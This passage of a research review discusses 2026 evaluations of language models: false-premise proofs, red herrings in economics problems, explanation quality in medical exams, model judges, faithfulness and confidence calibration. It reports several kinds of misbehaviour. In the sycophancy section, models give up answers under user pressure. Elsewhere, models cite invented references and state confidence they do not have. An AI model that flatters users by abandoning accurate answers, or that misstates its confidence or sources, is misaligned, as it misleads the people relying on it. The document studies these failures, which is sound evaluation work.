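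Models from the spring of 2026 did far worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13.8% on the March edition, even though the scoring at the time gave full marks for admitting failure. The February edition included a false statement about every dimension from two upward, which is true in two dimensions but false in three. Every model got it wrong, and most proved the two-dimensional case and assumed the others followed.

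The instruction to prove the statement explains only part of this. When Dekoninck and colleagues let Gemini 3.1 Pro decide whether each March statement was true or false, it was right about 81.3% of the true ones but only 60.7% of the false ones. In another experiment, letting the model criticize and revise its proof up to twice raised its score from 13.8% to 34.8%. The models usually tried to patch a flawed proof instead of questioning the statement. By August, GPT-6 Astra claimed no proofs in 168 responses. It identified the statement as false in 77 and said it could not prove it in the other 91.

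The grading appears reliable. The judge agreed with a human on 95 of 100 responses, and three of the five disagreements were the human's mistakes. It is less clear how far the results apply outside mathematics. A model can sometimes refute a mathematical claim by calculating a small example, but it can't refute a false claim about history or a patient's past treatment this way.

### Red herrings in a graduate economics exam

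A question containing a red herring can consist entirely of true statements, but the model has to identify which ones are relevant. In earlier experiments, adding one irrelevant clause lowered models' performance on school mathematics problems by up to 65%. Akimitsu tested the effect on harder problems using the Graduate Economic Reasoning Benchmark (GERB), a set of 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems on subjects such as monopoly, labor supply and price ceilings. Each problem has one correct answer and a worked solution.

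A second version of each problem adds a red herring, a passage that looks relevant but changes neither the answer nor the method. The original problems have a median length of 226 words, and the red herring typically adds 37. Akimitsu posed both versions with and without the sentence "Provide a complete explanation." This made 240 prompts, which 38 models answered in five rounds, always in a new conversation. Of the 45,600 planned responses, 45,402 received a score. The others were incomplete or failed for technical reasons.

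The main advantage of this design is that it compares two versions of the same problem. The problems vary enormously in difficulty, but both versions share the difficulty of the underlying problem. If a model has seen a similar problem in training, that should also help it about equally with both versions.

| Condition | Correct answer | Correct reasoning | Answer follows from the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
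| No explanation requested, original | 55.2% | | |
| No explanation requested, red herring | 43.6% | | |
| Explanation requested, original | 62.2% | 57.9% | 85.9% |
| Explanation requested, red herring | 49.1% | 45.9% | 84.6% |

(The empty cells are deliberate. Without a request, only some responses contained an explanation, and these are not a fair sample.)

The red herring lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points overall (95% confidence interval about 7 to 18 points). The models lost roughly a fifth of the answers they would otherwise have got right. Of the 38 models, 37 did worse with the red herring, and the most affected lost 27.3 points. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4, gained 0.2 points, well within the margin of error.

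Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points but did not reduce the drop caused by the red herring. The red herring lowered accuracy by 11.6 points without the request and by 13.1 points with it, a difference small enough to be chance. Writing out the steps evidently helped the models solve the problems but did not help them notice that a passage was irrelevant.

The last column of the table, which Akimitsu calls coherence, matters most to anyone who relies on explanations to catch errors. The red herring lowered the share of responses with correct reasoning by 12 points, but the share in which the answer followed from the reasoning fell by only 1.3 points. With the red herring, 84.6% of responses were coherent and only 49.1% were correct, so at least 35.5% were coherent and wrong, which is about 70% of all the wrong answers. A reader who checked only whether the answer followed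 from the reasoning would have accepted them.

### Did reasoning models resist the red herring?

A model with a reasoning mode might use it to discard the irrelevant passage before replying. Akimitsu compared three groups of models. The last column, calculated from the other figures, gives each group's loss as a share of its original accuracy.

| Group | Models | Original | Red herring | Loss in points | Relative loss |
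|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons by default | 17 | 66.5% | 55.1% | 11.4 | 17% |
| Has a reasoning mode, not on by default | 16 | 54.9% | 42.1% | 12.8 | 23% |
| Has no reasoning mode | 5 | 44.3% | 30.4% | 13.9 | 31% |

The losses in points do not differ significantly between the groups, and Akimitsu concludes that the ability to reason gives no protection. But the models that reason by default kept a larger share of their correct answers, which suggests a more cautious reading. The groups also differ in age, size and developer, and one has only five models. Running the same models with reasoning on and off would be a better test. The models that reason by default still lost more than 11 points, so reasoning did not make them immune.

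The red herring also made answers slightly less consistent over the five rounds in models that reason by default, and slightly more consistent in models without a reasoning mode. The changes were only one or two points on the consistency scale. But the models without a reasoning mode also became less accurate, so anyone who measures confidence by agreement between answers would rate them as slightly more confident when they were wrong more often.

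### Did the models become more confident?

The title of the study, *Wrong and More Confident*, overstates its evidence. Akimitsu had the models rate each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 in separate conversations, without solving it, but did not ask them how likely their answers were to be right. On average, they rated the versions with a red herring 0.18 points easier. The standard error was 0.10, so the 95% confidence interval just includes zero (p = 0.071).

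Even a clear effect would be hard to interpret, because rated difficulty is only a proxy for confidence. A model can rate a problem as easy for an economist and still have low confidence in its own answer. The ratings also predicted accuracy poorly. Accuracy on the original problems was about 67% in each of the two groups rated easiest, and the correlation between rating and accuracy was only −0.185. The ratings therefore do not show that red herrings make models more confident, though they do suggest that the models did not identify the added passage as an obstacle.

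Akimitsu also reports that the red herring lowered accuracy most on problems that a model had rated as easy. Accuracy fell by 17.6 points in the quarter rated easiest and by 6.1 points in the quarter rated hardest. Part of this difference arises because a model can't lose accuracy on a problem it never solves. Even without the red herring, 42.3% of model-problem pairs in the hardest quarter produced no correct answers, compared with 14.2% in the easiest. When Akimitsu kept only pairs with at least 50% accuracy on the original version, the trend shrank by half and was no longer statistically significant.

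### How far to trust the economics result

The main finding is much better supported than the one about difficulty. Another model, Grok 4.3, marked the responses against the correct answer and worked solution. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked a sample again and agreed about the final answer in 97.6% of cases. A fixed rule marked 7,434 of the simplest answers without any model, and on these the red herring lowered accuracy even more, by 21 points. Marking errors by the judge model are therefore unlikely to explain the finding.

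Errors in the answer key are a smaller problem here than on Humanity's Last Exam. If the key is wrong, models will score close to zero on both versions of the problem, which makes the measured effect too small. A red herring that accidentally changes the correct answer would be more serious, because the results would show a drop in accuracy that didn't happen. Akimitsu is the study's only author and shares the problems only on request, to keep them out of training data, so few other economists are likely to have checked for such mistakes.

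The models are also no longer the latest. They include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but no GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models and nothing as recent as Claude Opus 5.5. Every model ran at its default settings, which left the Claude models' reasoning mode off. Accuracy and damage were unrelated across the 38 models, and the most accurate models lost anywhere from 2 to 23 points. Stronger successors may therefore not be more resistant, but they would have to be tested to find out.

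### Pressure from the user

A user can talk a model out of a correct answer. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user at the expense of accuracy, which researchers often report as a single rate for each model. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) found that the rate depends mostly on the question. They tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning switched off. The model first answered a neutral question. Over the next three turns, the user insisted on a particular wrong answer, more firmly each time. They counted a conversation as a concession if the model's last reply endorsed the user's answer and its first had not.

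| Type of question | Conversations that ended in a concession |
|---|---|
| Established facts | 1.3% |
| Logic puzzles in which one clue refutes the user's answer | 6.4% |
| Logic puzzles in which 4 to 16 clues are needed to refute it | 29.7% |
| Quantities that nobody knows | 8.0% |

The puzzles describe, for example, several neighbors and their pets. Each easy question was paired with a hard one about the same puzzle and clues, so they differed only in the effort needed to check the user's claim. When checking the claim took 12 or 16 clues, the models conceded in 48% of conversations. The highest rate, 77%, was for personal choices, which have no correct answer, so that rate doesn't measure accuracy.

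Most of the concessions on hard puzzles came when a model was working on a puzzle it usually failed. Yang and colleagues used each model's first replies in other conversations to determine which puzzles it could solve. Models conceded in 114 of 321 conversations (35.5%) about puzzles they usually failed, compared with 11 of 310 (3.5%) about puzzles they usually solved. In those 114 conversations, the model replaced one wrong answer with another or gave up a lucky guess, rather than abandoning something it knew.

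Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, repeated the test with maximum reasoning. Neither conceded in any of their 1,196 scored conversations about puzzles and systems of equations. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 98.1% of the hard puzzles before the user objected, up from 24.4%, so it almost always had a correct answer to defend. The result slightly overstates Claude Sonnet 5's performance because its replies on 14 questions, most of them among the largest problems, exceeded the length limit and did not count.

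How the user objected had little effect on how often chatbots conceded. Across all types of question, they conceded in 15.0% of conversations when the user used plain repetition, 12.9% when the user used appeals to authority and other fallacies, and 13.2% when the user used emotional appeals. Of the concessions that lasted to the end of the conversation, 84% began right after the first objection.

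These conversations followed a script, and unlike most public chatbots, the models had no standing instructions from a developer. The tests did not include GPT-6 or Claude Fable models. Other studies report higher rates. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed their answers in 4% to 11% of cases when asked only "Are you sure?" and in 15% to 34% after a false counterclaim. OpenAI's o3 gave up correct judgments in 18% of trials. A low rate on established facts therefore does not guarantee a low rate on other tasks.

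### When an objection helps

An objection can also prompt a model to correct a mistake, and a study that counts only abandoned correct answers misses this. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) measured both effects in four small open models. Each model answered a multiple-choice question, and the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model then wrote a response of limited length before giving its final answer.

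Let a be the accuracy before the objection, c the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and k the share of right answers that it abandons. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k

The objection raises a model's accuracy if a, the share of questions it first answered correctly, is below c / (c + k), where c is the share of wrong answers it corrects and k is the share of right answers it abandons. Qwen3-4B first answered 66% of general-knowledge questions correctly. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones, so its accuracy rose by 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136 = 0.057, or 5.7 points. With a limit of 96 tokens, it corrected 12.3% and abandoned 8.4%, and its accuracy fell by 1.3 points, a change too small to distinguish from chance. A test that cuts replies short can therefore make objections look more harmful than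 they are.

Qwen3-4B sometimes abandoned correct answers even when its confidence in them was high. Even with room for a long reply, it abandoned 11.3% of the correct answers to which it had assigned a token probability of at least 90%.

*Not One Belief* (2026) reached a different conclusion about corrections, finding that empty challenges led models to abandon correct answers but not to fix wrong ones. Lee's models had at most 8 billion parameters, so larger models may not match either result. The formula still applies to any model, and its threshold rises with accuracy. If a model is right 95% of the time, asking "Are you sure?" after every answer raises its accuracy only if it corrects wrong answers at more than 19 times the rate at which it abandons right ones.

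## Judging the explanation as well as the answer

An answer key can't show whether a model had good reasons for its answer. In the software testing study, the answer and its explanation got different marks in 11.8% of responses. Researchers have since looked for the same mismatch in medicine, science and mathematics. Their estimates of how often a right answer comes with a faulty explanation range from less than 5% to more than two-thirds. Some of this spread comes from differences between models, but much of it comes from how researchers defined a fault.

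### Five ways to mark an explanation

| Method | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with a rubric (a list of points to look for) | False claims, unsafe advice and missing points that are on the list | Faults that the list does not cover |
| Comparison with a worked solution | Departures from an argument known to be good | The merit of a different but equally good argument, unless the marker allows for it |
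| Step-by-step checking | The place where an argument goes wrong | Steps that should be there but are not |
| A model judge | Many of the same faults, across thousands of explanations | Faults that sound plausible |
| A formal proof checker | Any step that does not follow from earlier ones | A formal statement that differs from what people meant, or a proof that no reader can understand |

A rubric can be general or written for one question. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) offers a general one for medicine. Its criteria, scored from 1 to 5, include validity (whether the evidence supports each step), coherence (whether a reader can follow the argument) and completeness (whether the critical steps are there). A response containing only true statements can still score 2 for completeness if it omits a fact that would change the treatment.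 Jiang and colleagues have not yet tested whether different raters give the same scores.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, wrote a separate rubric for each of 1,536 medical questions. Physicians divided the expected responses into 6,411 small criteria that a marker can judge one at a time, and linked every medical claim to a passage in a published source. The marking is therefore easy to audit, but it favors long responses, which have more chances to meet a criterion. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro for detailed responses instead of concise ones, the median length rose from about 500 to 1,900 characters and the score also rose.

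Checking only the steps a model writes can make its explanation look better than it is. According to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of reasoning models, about 90% of the steps that leading models write in medical cases agree with established knowledge, but the models usually score between 70% and 80% for completeness.

### Measuring agreement between markers

If two markers often disagree about the same explanations, their marks are weak evidence of quality. The share of cases on which they agree can be misleading, however, because two markers who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

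κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In *FaithMed* (2026), two Gemini models judged medical reasoning on five dimensions. On framing the clinical question, they agreed 93% of the time and gave average scores of 0.90 and 0.89. If every score is a pass or a fail, two judges who passed responses at random at those rates would agree 0.90 × 0.89 + 0.10 × 0.11 = 81.2% of the time. Kappa is therefore about (0.93 − 0.812) / (1 − 0.812) = 0.63, close to the published 0.62. On appraising evidence, the models agreed only 79% of the time, but kappa was still 0.58 because passes and fails were more evenly balanced, which makes chance agreement less likely.

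A raw agreement figure is therefore hard to interpret on its own. For example, *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) found that three model judges matched a clinical expert on 93% to 95% of 552 criteria, but does not report kappa.

Experts also disagree. Zhao and colleagues compared each of three physicians' ratings with a reference based on the other two, and a fourth physician settled disagreements. The average kappa was 0.81 overall, but individual physicians' values ranged from 0.48 to 0.69 on whether a response had applied the evidence correctly to the patient. This disagreement limits every other method, because researchers can't precisely validate a model judge against experts who disagree.

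### Medical examinations

*Performance of Plug-In Augmented ChatGPT and Its Ability to Quantify Uncertainty*, a German study published in 2025 by Madrid, Diehl and colleagues, recorded each answer and its justification separately. The investigators put 541 questions from the spring 2023 medical licensing examination to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 answered 69% correctly, and the investigators found a logical justification in 89% of its responses. For GPT-4, the figures were 91% and 97%.

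GPT-4 with plug-ins for calculation and search, the one version analyzed in more detail, gave a logical justification for all 493 of its right answers, but also for 36 of its 48 wrong ones. A reader who accepted only the justified answers would have been right 93% of the time (493 of 529), barely better than the 91% for someone who accepted every answer.

Madrid and colleagues also classified the wrong answers, treating each as "answer A because of information B". In an information error, B is false. In a logical error, B is true but does not support A. In what they call a reasoning error, B is true and supports A, but A is still not the right choice, usually because several options are defensible and another matters more. Reasoning errors made up 26 of the 48 wrong answers by GPT-4 without plug-ins, and a marker who checked only the facts and the logic would have missed all 26.

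The study can't show how often a right answer had a wrong reason, because the investigators looked for these errors only in wrong answers. They met to discuss uncertain cases but did not report a measure of agreement.

Jin and colleagues studied GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, in 2024. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their finding that the model gave flawed explanations for more than a third of the medical image questions it answered correctly. The result is dated, since OpenAI has replaced the model several times.

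GPT-5 did much better in August 2025. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Singh and Chandrasekhar (2026) gave it 203 questions from an American examination for trainee orthopedic surgeons, and it answered 78.3% correctly. A single reviewer compared the reasoning behind 44 randomly chosen correct answers with the official explanations and gave full marks to 42. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval for the share of correct answers with less than full marks for reasoning runs from about 1% to 15%.

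Some of the same explanations also cited unreliable references. Singh and Chandrasekhar had asked for one supporting reference per answer, and it was either invented or did not support the claim for 7 of the 44 right answers and 22 of the 44 wrong ones. They concluded that a third of the references were unreliable, but that share applies to this sample, in which half the answers were wrong. Weighted by the model's actual accuracy, it would be about 23%.

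Zhao and colleagues tested ten newer systems, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. On multiple-choice questions about medical guidelines, every system got at least 311 of 319 right. The researchers also gave them 365 real laboratory reports without stating what the clinical problem was. In these cases, the systems earned only 18% to 45% of the available points for their written responses. The average scores for five parts of the task show where they lost points:

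| Part of the response | Average score |
|---|---|
| Identifying the relevant clinical information | 77% |
| Making clinical calculations | 39% |
| Stating the applicable rule and naming a source | 17% |
| Applying the evidence to the patient | 37% |
| Making a recommendation | 16% |

The systems applied evidence more often than they cited it, so some of the low marks reflect missing sources rather than medical errors. The laboratory cases also differ from the multiple-choice questions in content and length. The case results therefore do not show that the systems chose right answers for wrong reasons, but they do show that a near-perfect exam score is a poor guide to the quality of a written case assessment.

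### Small models and the choice of cut-off

Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues tested four open models with 8 to 27 billion parameters on the Spanish examination for medical residents, asking for a one-sentence reason for accepting or rejecting each option. They then used Llama-3.3-70B to judge the reasons against physicians' published comments on 108 questions. The judge could accept a reason that differed from the physician's if it was medically sound.

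Models gave an unsound reason for rejecting at least one wrong option in 13% (Gemma-3-27B) to 38% (Qwen3-8B) of their correct answers. In one case, MedGemma-27B correctly chose lung cancer as the most likely cause of a patient's newly swollen fingertips, but dismissed pulmonary fibrosis by incorrectly stating that it does not usually cause this sign.

These rates are probably too high. No physician checked the judge's marks, and Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues found that it made mistakes with double negatives. One option stated that a patient was unlikely to have much protein in the urine. The models rejected it for the same reason the physician did, that high protein was likely, but the judge marked this reason wrong for three of the four models. For Gemma-3-27B, 13% is only nine answers, so a few such mistakes would change the result noticeably.

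Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, reports much higher rates of flawed explanations for correct answers. The study used 10,734 reasoning traces, which are answers with the steps written out, from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The questions covered school mathematics, science and facts that had to be combined from several articles. Explanations were flawed for 50% of Mistral-7B's correct answers, 55% of Llama-3-8B's and 69% of Qwen-2.5-7B's. In Advani's example, a model asked for 15% of 80 multiplies 80 by 0.2 and reports 12, which is the right answer even though 80 × 0.2 is 16.

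Three model judges gave each step 1 point if it was correct, 0.5 if it was partly flawed and 0 if it was wrong. Advani averaged the scores over all the steps and called an explanation flawed if the average was below 0.8. Cut-offs of 0.7 and 0.9 were also under consideration, and they would treat some simple cases differently:

| Explanation | Average | Flawed at 0.7? | Flawed at 0.8? | Flawed at 0.9? |
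|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps, one partly flawed | 0.75 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Four steps, one wrong | 0.75 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Five steps, one wrong | 0.80 | No | No | Yes |
| Ten steps, two wrong | 0.80 | No | No | Yes |

When an explanation's score is an average over its steps, a minor slip can fail a two-step explanation, while a ten-step explanation passes with two false steps. Yet one false step is enough to break a chain of reasoning. Advani acknowledges that the average can miss failures of an explanation as a whole.

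The judges' mistakes also accumulate across steps. If they wrongly gave no points to 10% of sound steps, and these errors were independent, they would label 34% of sound four-step explanations as flawed (1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34). The judges' kappa of 0.657 on a sample of 500 steps does not rule this out, because it measures how much three models from 2024 agreed with one another, not whether they were right. Advani examined 1,000 flawed steps by hand, but did so to sort them by type of error.

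The study is good evidence that small models often give faulty steps alongside right answers. The figures of 50% to 69% depend too much on the judges and the cut-off to serve as general estimates, and the three models are several generations old. The table compares the studies that examined right answers.

| Study | Models | What counted as faulty | Share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4V | A flawed explanation of an image question | More than a third |
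| Singh and Chandrasekhar | GPT-5 | Less than full agreement with the official explanation | 5% (2 of 44) |
| Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues | Four open models, 8 to 27 billion parameters | An unsound reason for rejecting any wrong option | 13% to 38% |
| Advani | Three open models, 7 to 8 billion parameters | An average step score below 0.8 | 50% to 69% |

### Can a model recognize a wrong reason?

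Much of this research relies on model judges, so it matters whether they notice when a right answer has a bad explanation. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They told each model to answer a question correctly but give a wrong explanation as if it were right. They gave it the example that 2 + 2 is 4 because adding two and two gives five. In a separate request, they showed the same model its response and asked whether the response combined a correct answer with incorrect reasoning. They did the same for three other combinations of answer and explanation.

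Their score is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Each reply was yes or no, so a score of s means agreement in (1 + s) / 2 of cases.

| What the model had to write and then recognize | Average score | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, wrong reason | 0.79 | About 90% |
| Right answer, right reason | 0.66 | 83% |
| Right answer, wrong reason | 0.58 | 79% |
| Right answer, incomplete reason | −0.08 | 46% |

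On correct answers with wrong reasons, GPT-4o scored 1.00 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.90, but GPT-5 scored −0.05, which is no better than guessing. On average, the models could not reliably recognize an incomplete explanation.

The design allows for two other causes of these scores. The expected reply was always "yes", so a model that agreed with every description would have scored 1.00. Each model also judged its own writing, so a low score could mean that it had failed to write a wrong explanation. To separate these causes, researchers would need to test the models on a mix of sound and faulty explanations prepared by experts.

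A judge can also object to a faulty response for the wrong reason. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether judges noticed that an answer relied on an outdated technical document. In a pilot, a Gemini judge that saw only the citation objected to all 24 faulty answers but gave the right reason for only 11. Counting every objection as a success would have more than doubled its score.

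In *C2-Faith* (2026), researchers altered steps in chains of reasoning and asked OpenAI's o4-mini to find the changes. When the model missed a change, it tended to call the altered step "a valid next step" without testing it. It was more likely to miss changes in steps full of procedural words such as "substitute" and "cancel" than in steps with concrete mathematical expressions that it could check.

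Real students' work is also difficult to mark. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) found that every judge it tested made severe errors in marking at least 26% of students' mathematics solutions. The judges included GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, so strong mathematical ability was not enough to prevent these errors.

Judges do much better when an expert has already specified what to look for. Zhao and colleagues' automated grader reached a kappa of 0.861 against the majority vote of three physicians. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese medical test, compared judges with physicians on 997 rubric items using balanced F1, an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.850 and GPT-6.1 Sol 0.795, while the physicians scored 0.756 against one another. A much smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, did as well as Opus without a separate reasoning step.

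These results do not show that the judges are better than physicians, because a majority vote removes some individual errors and is therefore easier to match than another physician's marks. Zhao and colleagues also tested their grader on responses from only one model. Still, the results suggest that a judge is more reliable when it checks a specific criterion than when it has to find the fault itself. In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, two Claude models assigned broader labels to explanations of exam answers, such as the kind of reasoning or the potential danger. Their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.65, and no clinician had validated the labels.

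### Written proofs and proof checkers

Many mathematics problems ask for a proof, so the explanation is the whole answer. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) tested 11 leading reasoning models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full written proofs. The models had done well in competitions with short numerical answers, but they got low marks for their proofs.

Progress since then has been fast. At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each earned 35 of 42 points. Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that a model from the Chinese company Xiaohongshu (RedNote) achieved the first perfect score by an AI a year later. Research problems were harder. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that the best model scored "six or seven" out of ten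 in June 2026.

Model judges, like people, can miss a gap in a written proof. In a logic puzzle from *LogicGraph* (2026), one rule is that anything that is "operational" and has "dispensers" is "controlled". A model derived "controlled" from those two facts without citing the rule. The model judges accepted the step, apparently by filling in the missing rule. A formal checker rejected it because the conclusion does not follow from the two facts alone.

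A proof checker can check a proof only after someone has translated the statement and its proof into a formal language such as Lean. The program then accepts a step only if it follows from axioms, definitions or earlier results by one of a fixed set of rules. It does not matter how convincing the proof sounds or who wrote it.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend, but it is usually far shorter than the proof. A checked proof may also be a poor explanation, since it can be too long and technical for a reader to learn much from it.

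No rubric can settle a medical explanation in the same way. Clinical reasoning usually moves from incomplete evidence to a probable conclusion, so Jiang and colleagues do not require each step to follow with logical certainty. A program could check the deduction "this guideline applies to the patient, so the patient should get this drug", but not whether the guideline applies to someone with three other illnesses. Zhao and colleagues' physicians agreed least on this kind of question. Legal reasoning has the same difficulty, since two competent judges can disagree about whether a driver acted "reasonably" given the particular facts.

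### Sound and faithful explanations

All five methods test whether an explanation is sound, meaning that its statements are true and support the answer. A faithful explanation, by contrast, reports what produced the answer. A student who copies an answer from a neighbor and then adds a correct derivation has given a sound explanation that is not faithful. A student who writes "I guessed C because it was the longest option" may be giving a faithful explanation, but it is unsound because an option's length doesn't support the answer.

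To establish that an explanation is faithful, researchers have to change the evidence or the reasoning and see whether the answer changes, as Jiang and colleagues point out. Reading the explanation more carefully isn't enough. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues ran a simple version of this test on two models, using 171 exam questions that came with a medical image. They showed the models the right image, no image, or an image from another question.

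| Model | Right image | No image | Another question's image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 67.8% | 69.6% | 67.3% |
| MedGemma-27B | 62.6% | 64.9% | 63.2% |

Accuracy was nearly the same in all three conditions. The images affected 13% to 20% of individual answers, but the gains and losses canceled out. Each model answered more than half of the questions correctly in every condition, so it did not need the right image for those. If it had justified such an answer by describing a shadow on the X-ray, the description could have been accurate without being the reason for the answer. The models gave only an option number, so this experiment could not test whether any particular explanation was unfaithful. A fuller test would collect the explanation first and then change the features it mentions.

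Asking a model to explain its answer can change the answer. On the 108 questions with physicians' comments, Gemma-3-27B got 77% right when it only had to choose an option and 62% when it also had to give reasons. Its explanations are therefore not a reliable guide to how it answers when it isn't asked to explain.

Another approach is to ask models to predict their own behavior. Zeng and colleagues, cited by Jiang and colleagues, found that models often mispredicted how changing a prompt would affect their output. Further training improved the predictions, but the improvement did not consistently show that the models had special access to the processes behind their answers.

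Faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation reflects how the model reached its answer, matters more for some uses than others. A student can learn anatomy from a sound explanation even if the model reached its answer some other way, but a hospital that relies on the explanation to judge whether the model will read the next X-ray correctly needs it to be faithful as well as sound.

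## Comparing stated confidence with accuracy

Researchers can ask a model to state, as a percentage, how likely its answer is to be right, which an explanation does not show. They then compare this stated confidence with how often the model is right. In 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of Southern California did this with eleven models, which stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. The models were much too confident on hard questions and not confident enough on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect.

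### The Berkeley and USC study

Michael and colleagues preregistered their study, committing to a plan of analysis in advance. They tested five reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and six chat models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1. All date from 2025 or earlier, so the results do not describe current models.

On four of the six question sets, the models reasoned briefly in writing, chose an answer and stated how likely it was to be right. On the fifth, HaluEval, they were given an answer to each question and stated only the probability that it was correct. On the sixth, LifeEval, they predicted how long people live. The table averages the published results of the 11 models, and its last column uses unrounded figures.

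| Question set | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | Overconfidence in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| SAT reading comprehension | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| BoolQ (true/false trivia) | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| LSAT logic puzzles | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| LifeEval | 53% | 61% | +7 |
| HaluEval | 52% | 69% | +17 |

The same questions can be hard for one model and easy for another. On the logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, o3 and GPT-4o stated similar confidence (82% and 86%). But o3 was right 97% of the time and GPT-4o only 36%, so o3 was underconfident by 15 points and GPT-4o was overconfident by about 50.

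HaluEval's 52% is the share of supplied answers that were true, not a measure of the models' ability. A model that recognized every false answer would average 52% confidence. o3 averaged 54%, and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 96%. The prompt presented each answer as one the model had given earlier. This may have raised the averages, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's.

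The overall gap of 9 points depends on the mix of questions. If each of the six sets counts equally, mean confidence is about 80% and accuracy 73%, a gap of 7 points. A test of only SciQ and SAT questions would have shown underconfidence.

The researchers kept only questions that every model had answered in a readable form, which left 86 of the 230 logic puzzles. They also dropped 54 replies in which a model hedged with phrases such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because their plan had no rule for scoring them. This removed some of the clearest expressions of doubt.

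### How LifeEval works

The question sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty, so a comparison between them can't isolate the effect of difficulty. Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to vary the difficulty while keeping the task the same. Each question works as follows:

1. The prompt gives a person's sex and minimum age, such as an American man who has lived at least 25 years.
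2. The model guesses the age at which he will die, for example 78.
3. The model states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the true age. Each question uses one of these ranges.
4. The researchers calculate the true probability from the US Social Security Administration's life tables, which give the chance of dying at every age.

Let a be the minimum age, k the model's guess and r the permitted distance in years. Let q_i be the chance that a person who is alive at age i dies at that age. Then

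chance of reaching age i = (1 − q_a) × (1 − q_(a+1)) × … × (1 − q_(i−1))

true probability = Σ (chance of reaching age i) × q_i, for i from k − r to k + r

Suppose a man has reached 90, and the model guesses that he will die at 91, give or take one year. If the chances of dying at 90, 91 and 92 are 16%, 18% and 20% for men who reach each age (rounded figures for illustration), the true probability that the guess is right is 0.16 + 0.84 × 0.18 + 0.84 × 0.82 × 0.20 ≈ 0.45. A model that stated 60% would be overconfident by 15 points. The score doesn't depend on when a particular man died, so luck does not affect it.

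The models stated 34.2% confidence on average at the narrowest range, one year either way, but their true chance of being right was 9.6%. At the widest range, 20 years either way, they stated 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%. Stated confidence rose by 46 points between the two ranges, while the true chance rose by 82.

The models' guesses were nearly as good as possible. The best possible guess to each question would have been right 56.8% of the time on average, while the reasoning models were right 54.2% of the time and the chat models 52.8%. Their calibration differed far more, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037 for reasoning models and 0.150 for chat models. The difference in calibration must therefore come mainly from the confidence the models stated.

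Michael and colleagues also measured how quickly overconfidence rises with difficulty, which they define as 1 minus the best achievable probability. A slope of 0 means that overconfidence is the same at every level of difficulty. A slope of 1 means that the model's confidence does not respond to difficulty at all. The average was 0.168 for reasoning models and 0.732 for chat models, with wide variation within each group:

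| Model | True chance of being right | Mean stated confidence | ECE | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.031 | 0.053 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (reasoning) | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.063 | 0.327 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (chat) | 53.8% | 63.6% | 0.098 | 0.192 |
| GPT-4o (chat) | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.085 | 0.604 |
| Claude Haiku 3 (chat) | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 0.996 |

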